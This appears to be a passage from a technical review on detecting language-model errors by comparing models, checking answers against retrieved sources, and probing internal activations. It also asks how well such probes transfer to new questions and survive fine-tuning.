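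A monitor that compares two models needs the second to be accurate as well as different from the first. Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and makes consistent errors on 100. If the second model repeats ten of those errors, disagreement between the models exposes the other 90. But if the second model also gets 150 of the 700 wrong, disagreement raises a false alarm on each of those 150.

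Tan and colleagues' figure comes from one pair of models, and other pairs may share more errors. Models trained on the same web pages can pick up the same misconceptions. Post-training can add to the overlap when developers train one model on another's outputs. Olmo 3 Think's reasoning examples, for instance, came from only two other models. If "Toronto" were a common error in those examples, several models could give that answer, so answers from different companies' models aren't necessarily independent.

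A diversity objective matters less here if the monitor compares each model's most probable answer, because variety in one model's answers has no effect unless it changes the most probable one. Open-ended questions remain a problem, because two good models may recommend different shops even if neither was trained for diversity.

### Checking against outside sources

Comparison with an outside source is the only one of these signals that can expose an error every model shares. It usually involves searching for relevant documents and using a classifier or another model to check whether they support the answer. Villani and colleagues note that this adds delay and depends on what the search covers.

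In Liu's tests on 100 HotpotQA questions, supplying passages raised a word-overlap score for the model's answers from 0.12 to 0.78. Token entropy was no better than chance at predicting which questions would benefit (AUROC 0.485). An operator who searched only when token entropy was high would have missed many of the questions where searching would have helped.

Even with the right document, a monitor can miss errors. Liu gave an entailment classifier TruthfulQA's own reference answers, which no real monitor would have, and it still detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.582. The classifier had just 70 million parameters, so a stronger one would probably do better. Combining its score with token entropy raised the AUROC to 0.638, which suggests that the two caught partly different errors.

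Kim and colleagues tried to correct errors as well as detect them. Methods that supplied external knowledge fixed about 20% of the persistent errors detected, while most other methods fixed almost none. The 20% figure may be low because searches failed to return the missing fact. A search can also return pages that repeat the misconception, and the check would then confirm the error.

If retrieval finds a useful document for 70% of wrong answers, and the checker rejects 90% of those answers, the monitor catches 63% of errors. When retrieval finds no useful document, the operator has to decide whether to treat the lack of support as a warning, which would produce false alarms on true but obscure answers.

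Diversity training can change the result only by changing the search or the answer, since it doesn't affect the documents. Wordier answers may fail an entailment check here too, even if the source supports their main point.

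## Can a model's internal activations replace repeated sampling?

Internal activations can only partly replace repeated sampling. A probe, a small classifier trained on these activations, can recover much of the signal in semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. A probe trained on whether answers were correct may also catch errors the model makes consistently, which repeated sampling can't. But probes often fail on kinds of questions missing from their training data, and nobody seems to have tested whether a probe trained before diversity-promoting fine-tuning still works afterwards.

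### How a probe works

As a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, each list has 3,072 numbers. To train a probe, a developer runs the model on a set of questions, saves the list from one layer at one token, and gives each question a label of 0 or 1. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the saved list, w holds one weight for each number in it, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Training chooses w and b so that p is high for examples labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0. The developer typically tries many layers and keeps the one that works best on held-out questions. The language model itself doesn't change.

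Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run, much like token entropy. It can use the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has answered, or at a token at the end of the answer. A probe that uses only the question must give the same score to "Ottawa" and "Toronto" as answers to the same question.

### Probes that predict disagreement

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, they saved the activations from one answer, sampled ten more answers, and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They then chose the threshold that best split the scores into high and low groups. Training requires a lot of sampling but not the correct answers, and the trained probe needs no repeated sampling.

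The probes predicted the high and low labels with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, and did only slightly worse when given only the question. Some of this performance came from a shortcut. Many questions in BioASQ, a biomedical question set, have yes-or-no answers and therefore low entropy, so a probe can often predict the label by recognising the question type.

The results of a second test are harder to explain by a shortcut. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The probe had not been trained on such passages. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too.

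The weakness of this approach is that its labels come from sampling. If a model asked for Canada's capital answers "Toronto" ten times, its semantic entropy is zero and the training label is "low", just as it would be for ten answers of "Ottawa". A probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would miss every error that sampling misses and repeat its false alarms. For example, if diversity training made a model recommend a different shop each time, a probe trained on those samples would learn to mark shopping questions as uncertain.

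An imperfect probe can catch some consistent errors that repeated sampling misses. Suppose ten questions about obscure athletes produce similar activations, and the model's sampled answers vary on nine of them but repeat one wrong name on the tenth. A simple probe will give all ten about a 90% chance of high entropy, so it flags the tenth answer even though sampling labeled that question "low". This is less likely to help with a widely held misconception, whose activations may more closely resemble those of a well-known fact.

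Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, suggest that smoothing helps their method in this way. They train a small network, called the student, to predict the whole distribution of a model's answers from its activations at the end of the question. For each of 4,000 training questions, they sample 32 answers and convert them to embeddings. The student describes where those embeddings should fall as a mixture of up to ten bell-shaped clusters. Its uncertainty score is

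H₂ = −log ∫ q(z)² dz,

where q is the predicted density over embeddings z. The integral is large when the predicted answers are close together, which makes the score low. The equivalent for separate meanings is −log₂ Σp². For four answers of "Toronto", three of "Montreal" and three of "Ottawa", this gives 1.56 bits, almost the same as their semantic entropy.

On TriviaQA, the student detected errors with a higher AUROC than the spread of the 32 sampled embeddings on four of seven models, averaging 0.708 against 0.699. Its area under the precision-recall curve was higher on all seven. On open-ended MMLU questions, its AUROC was higher on only one model.

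This is weak evidence that smoothing helps much. The researchers had compressed the embeddings to 16 dimensions, which suited the student but weakened the sampled spread. With 128 dimensions, the sampled spread reached 0.757 and the student only 0.703. Students also tended to detect errors better when they ranked questions more like their sampled targets did. We would expect the opposite if the main benefit came from departing from those targets. The most direct test would be a separate score for the student on questions where every sample agreed, but the paper doesn't include one.

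The table shows average AUROCs for the same seven models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | Needs correct answers for training? | TriviaQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy from samples | No training | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | No | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | No | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Correctness probe | Yes | 0.771 | 0.679 |

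The student's predicted density can also score a particular answer, but the score mostly reflects whether the answer is of a plausible kind, as "Toronto" is for a question about a capital. On TriviaQA, the score separated a model's answers from answers to unrelated questions with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, but it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62.

### Probes that predict correctness

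A correctness probe learns from answers labeled right or wrong, so a consistent error is still labeled wrong. The probe can learn from that label only if the activations distinguish the error from a right answer. This is plausible for the errors in *HACK*, where models gave wrong answers with high certainty to questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested correctness probes on TruthfulQA in *The Confidence Manifold*. They gave 11 models (124 million to 14 billion parameters) a right and a wrong answer to each question and trained probes on the activations at the answer's last token. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 on the four models for which the paper also reports semantic entropy, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy.

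The gap is large, but the two scores may come from different tasks. Semantic entropy is computed per question, so the right and wrong answers in a pair would have the same score, and the AUROC over all pairs would be exactly 0.5. The researchers presumably evaluated semantic entropy some other way, perhaps on answers the models wrote themselves. The weak result for semantic entropy is still believable, since Liu also found it close to chance on TruthfulQA.

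The advantage of probes also seems specific to misconceptions. On three more ordinary question sets, Qwen2-7B's own estimate of whether an answer was true reached 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier based on its activations.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used answers the models generated themselves. They trained a correctness probe on activations at the end of the question, then combined its score with semantic entropy in a second logistic regression. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe's scores for these answers varied widely and often showed higher risk for the wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence here that a probe can catch consistent errors, though the paper shows it in a plot without giving an AUROC for this group.

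| Questions | Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ | Average of four | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| MedicalQA | Average of four | 0.702 | 0.659 | 0.691 |

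The study also measured selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its risk score is low enough. Like Yu and colleagues' measure, one of the study's measures averages over every possible cut-off, but it averages the error rate and then subtracts the lowest average that any ranking could achieve.

Suppose one of four answers is wrong. If the system ranks it as the riskiest, the error rates among the safest one, two, three and four answers are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, and the excess is zero. If the system ranks it as the safest, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the excess is 0.46. Confident errors therefore increase the excess sharply.

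The other measure, target calibration error, is the gap between the system's error rate and a chosen target. The operator picks a target, such as 10%, and sets the threshold to meet it on one group of questions. If the error rate on new questions is 16%, the gap is six percentage points. The study averages these gaps over targets from 5% to 30%.

Adding the probe sometimes helped a lot. For Gemma on TriviaQA, it cut target calibration error from 0.215 to 0.057. For Ministral on BioASQ, the combined score made it possible to bring the error rate below 15% without refusing nearly every question, which wasn't possible with semantic entropy alone.

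The paper concludes that combining the probe with another signal generally helps, but its full results are mixed when that signal is semantic entropy. Across 12 pairs of model and question set, adding the probe improved AUROC in five, excess risk in seven and target calibration error in five. Adding it to the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, a weaker signal that takes less compute, helped much more consistently, raising AUROC in 10 of 12 pairs. Each test used only about 150 questions, so many of the individual differences could be noise.

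Combining the probe with semantic entropy did worse than semantic entropy alone, even though the combination could have given the probe no weight. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the combination on the same 700 questions they had used to train the probe. A probe with thousands of parameters can fit those questions closely and look more reliable on them than it would on new ones, so the combination may give it too much weight. Fitting the combination on questions the probe wasn't trained on should reduce this problem.

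### Do probes detect errors or only hard topics?

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting anything about a particular answer. Suppose half of the questions are about geography, where a model is right 90% of the time, and half are about sport, where it is right 30% of the time. A probe that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.81 but would do no better than chance within either topic.

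This matters for Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues' probe because the probe reads only the question. It may have learned which topics are hard for the model, and their results don't show whether it learned this or a more specific sign of error. Recognising hard topics is still useful to an operator whose users keep asking about the same topics.

Cho and colleagues' design controls for topic and difficulty, since both answers in a pair respond to the same question. Length doesn't explain their result either, because a probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54. Their probe also reached 0.93 on unseen paraphrases.

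The probe might still partly detect denials, a more specific shortcut. In a set about popular myths, the right answer is often a denial, such as "nothing happens", and it remains one when paraphrased.

The researchers also ran their probes on answers they had supplied themselves. A falsehood that a model would never have produced may be easy to detect from the model's activations, so success on supplied answers could overstate how many of a model's own errors a probe would catch. A stronger test would score the probe only on questions where all of a model's samples agree, with right and wrong answers matched by topic.

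### New kinds of questions

Probes that predict semantic entropy seem to transfer to new question sets better than probes that predict correctness. Kossen and colleagues found that the two did about equally well on the question sets they were trained on. On new sets, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher for short answers and 0.02 to 0.06 higher for longer ones, but still lower than that of sampling. The researchers suggest that correctness probes may learn which subjects a model knows well in one set, which doesn't help in another.

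Phillips, Wu and colleagues trained three Semantic Self-Distillation students on either TriviaQA or MMLU and tested them on the other dataset. Average AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 lower than for students trained and tested on the same dataset. On MMLU, it fell from 0.64 to 0.59, which removed more than a third of the students' advantage over chance.

Cho and colleagues' correctness probes transferred much worse. Trained only on TruthfulQA, they averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On HaluEval, a dataset of deliberately created false answers, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, but the direction of its weights was almost unrelated to that of the TruthfulQA probe. The activations contained a usable signal on both datasets, but no single set of weights could detect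 it on both.

Training on several question sets at once raised five instruction-tuned models' average scores on sets left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91. Mistral-7B's average rose from 0.39 to 0.81. These averages exclude HaluEval, the set with the worst mismatch. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks mostly point in different directions and that training on a larger mixture of tasks doesn't solve the problem. Joint training may work only when the new questions resemble some of the training questions, so an operator should test a probe on questions from its intended use.

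### Does a probe survive fine-tuning?

The closest evidence comes from ordinary post-training and is encouraging for simple facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) collected true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They subtracted a model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones and used the difference as the weights of a probe. A probe fitted to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B classified statements in its SFT and instruction-tuned versions with 78% to 99% accuracy. In every test, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe fitted to the later version itself.

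*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) similarly found that scores obtained by probing two base models remained useful in their fine-tuned versions. Some internal signals carry over less well. Du and colleagues almost eliminated the instruction-tuned Llama's refusals of harmful requests by removing a direction found in that model. When they instead removed the direction found in its base model, the refusal rate fell only from 98% to 95%.

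Refitting a probe after fine-tuning doesn't always restore its performance. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on question answering with LoRA and two related methods, then trained new correctness probes. The probes' AUROC rose for all nine combinations of model and method on TriviaQA, fell for all nine on NQ-Open, and rose for some and fell for others on SQuAD. Semantic entropy improved in all 27 cases. On NQ-Open, probes had beaten semantic entropy for two of the three original models, but semantic entropy beat the new probes for every fine-tuned model.

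This fine-tuning made answers more uniform in length, and Hu and colleagues found that lower variation in length went with better detection by sampling. Diversity training pushes in the opposite direction, so its effect on probes could differ too. It could interfere with an old probe in at least three ways:

- **The scores may shift.** If training adds the same vector d to every activation, every score before the logistic function changes by w · d. The ranking stays the same, but the old threshold no longer fits. A shift of 1 turns a reported probability of 50% into 73%.
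- **The useful direction may change.** The old weights would then rank answers less well, and a new threshold wouldn't help.
- **The labels may go out of date.** A probe trained on the old model's semantic entropy predicts how much the old model would have disagreed with itself. A correctness probe that reads only the question predicts whether the old model would have been right, but the new model may give a different answer.

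A correctness probe that reads the finished answer avoids the last problem, because its score can change with the answer the new model gives. Du and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the probe to keep working, but only for simple true-or-false statements.

A developer can compare the old probe, a refitted probe and semantic entropy by scoring them on the same labelled answers from the new model. Refitting may not need many labels. Cho and colleagues compared the activations for each GPT-2 answer with the average activations for right and wrong answers. With 25 labelled examples, this method reached about 90% of the AUROC it achieved with the full labelled set.

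### Models that outsiders can't inspect

The developer of a closed commercial model can run probes on it, but outside monitors normally see only its text. They could run that text through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this with five models. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text.

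An open model can probably detect only errors that conflict with something it has learned. It also can't show that the closed model had learned the right answer but gave a wrong one, since any sign of that would be in the closed model's own activations.

The same arrangement could help a developer who has just trained a model for diversity. The developer could run the new version's answers through the earlier version and its original probe. The probe would then use activations from the model it was fitted to, although unfamiliar wording in the new answers could still affect its scores.
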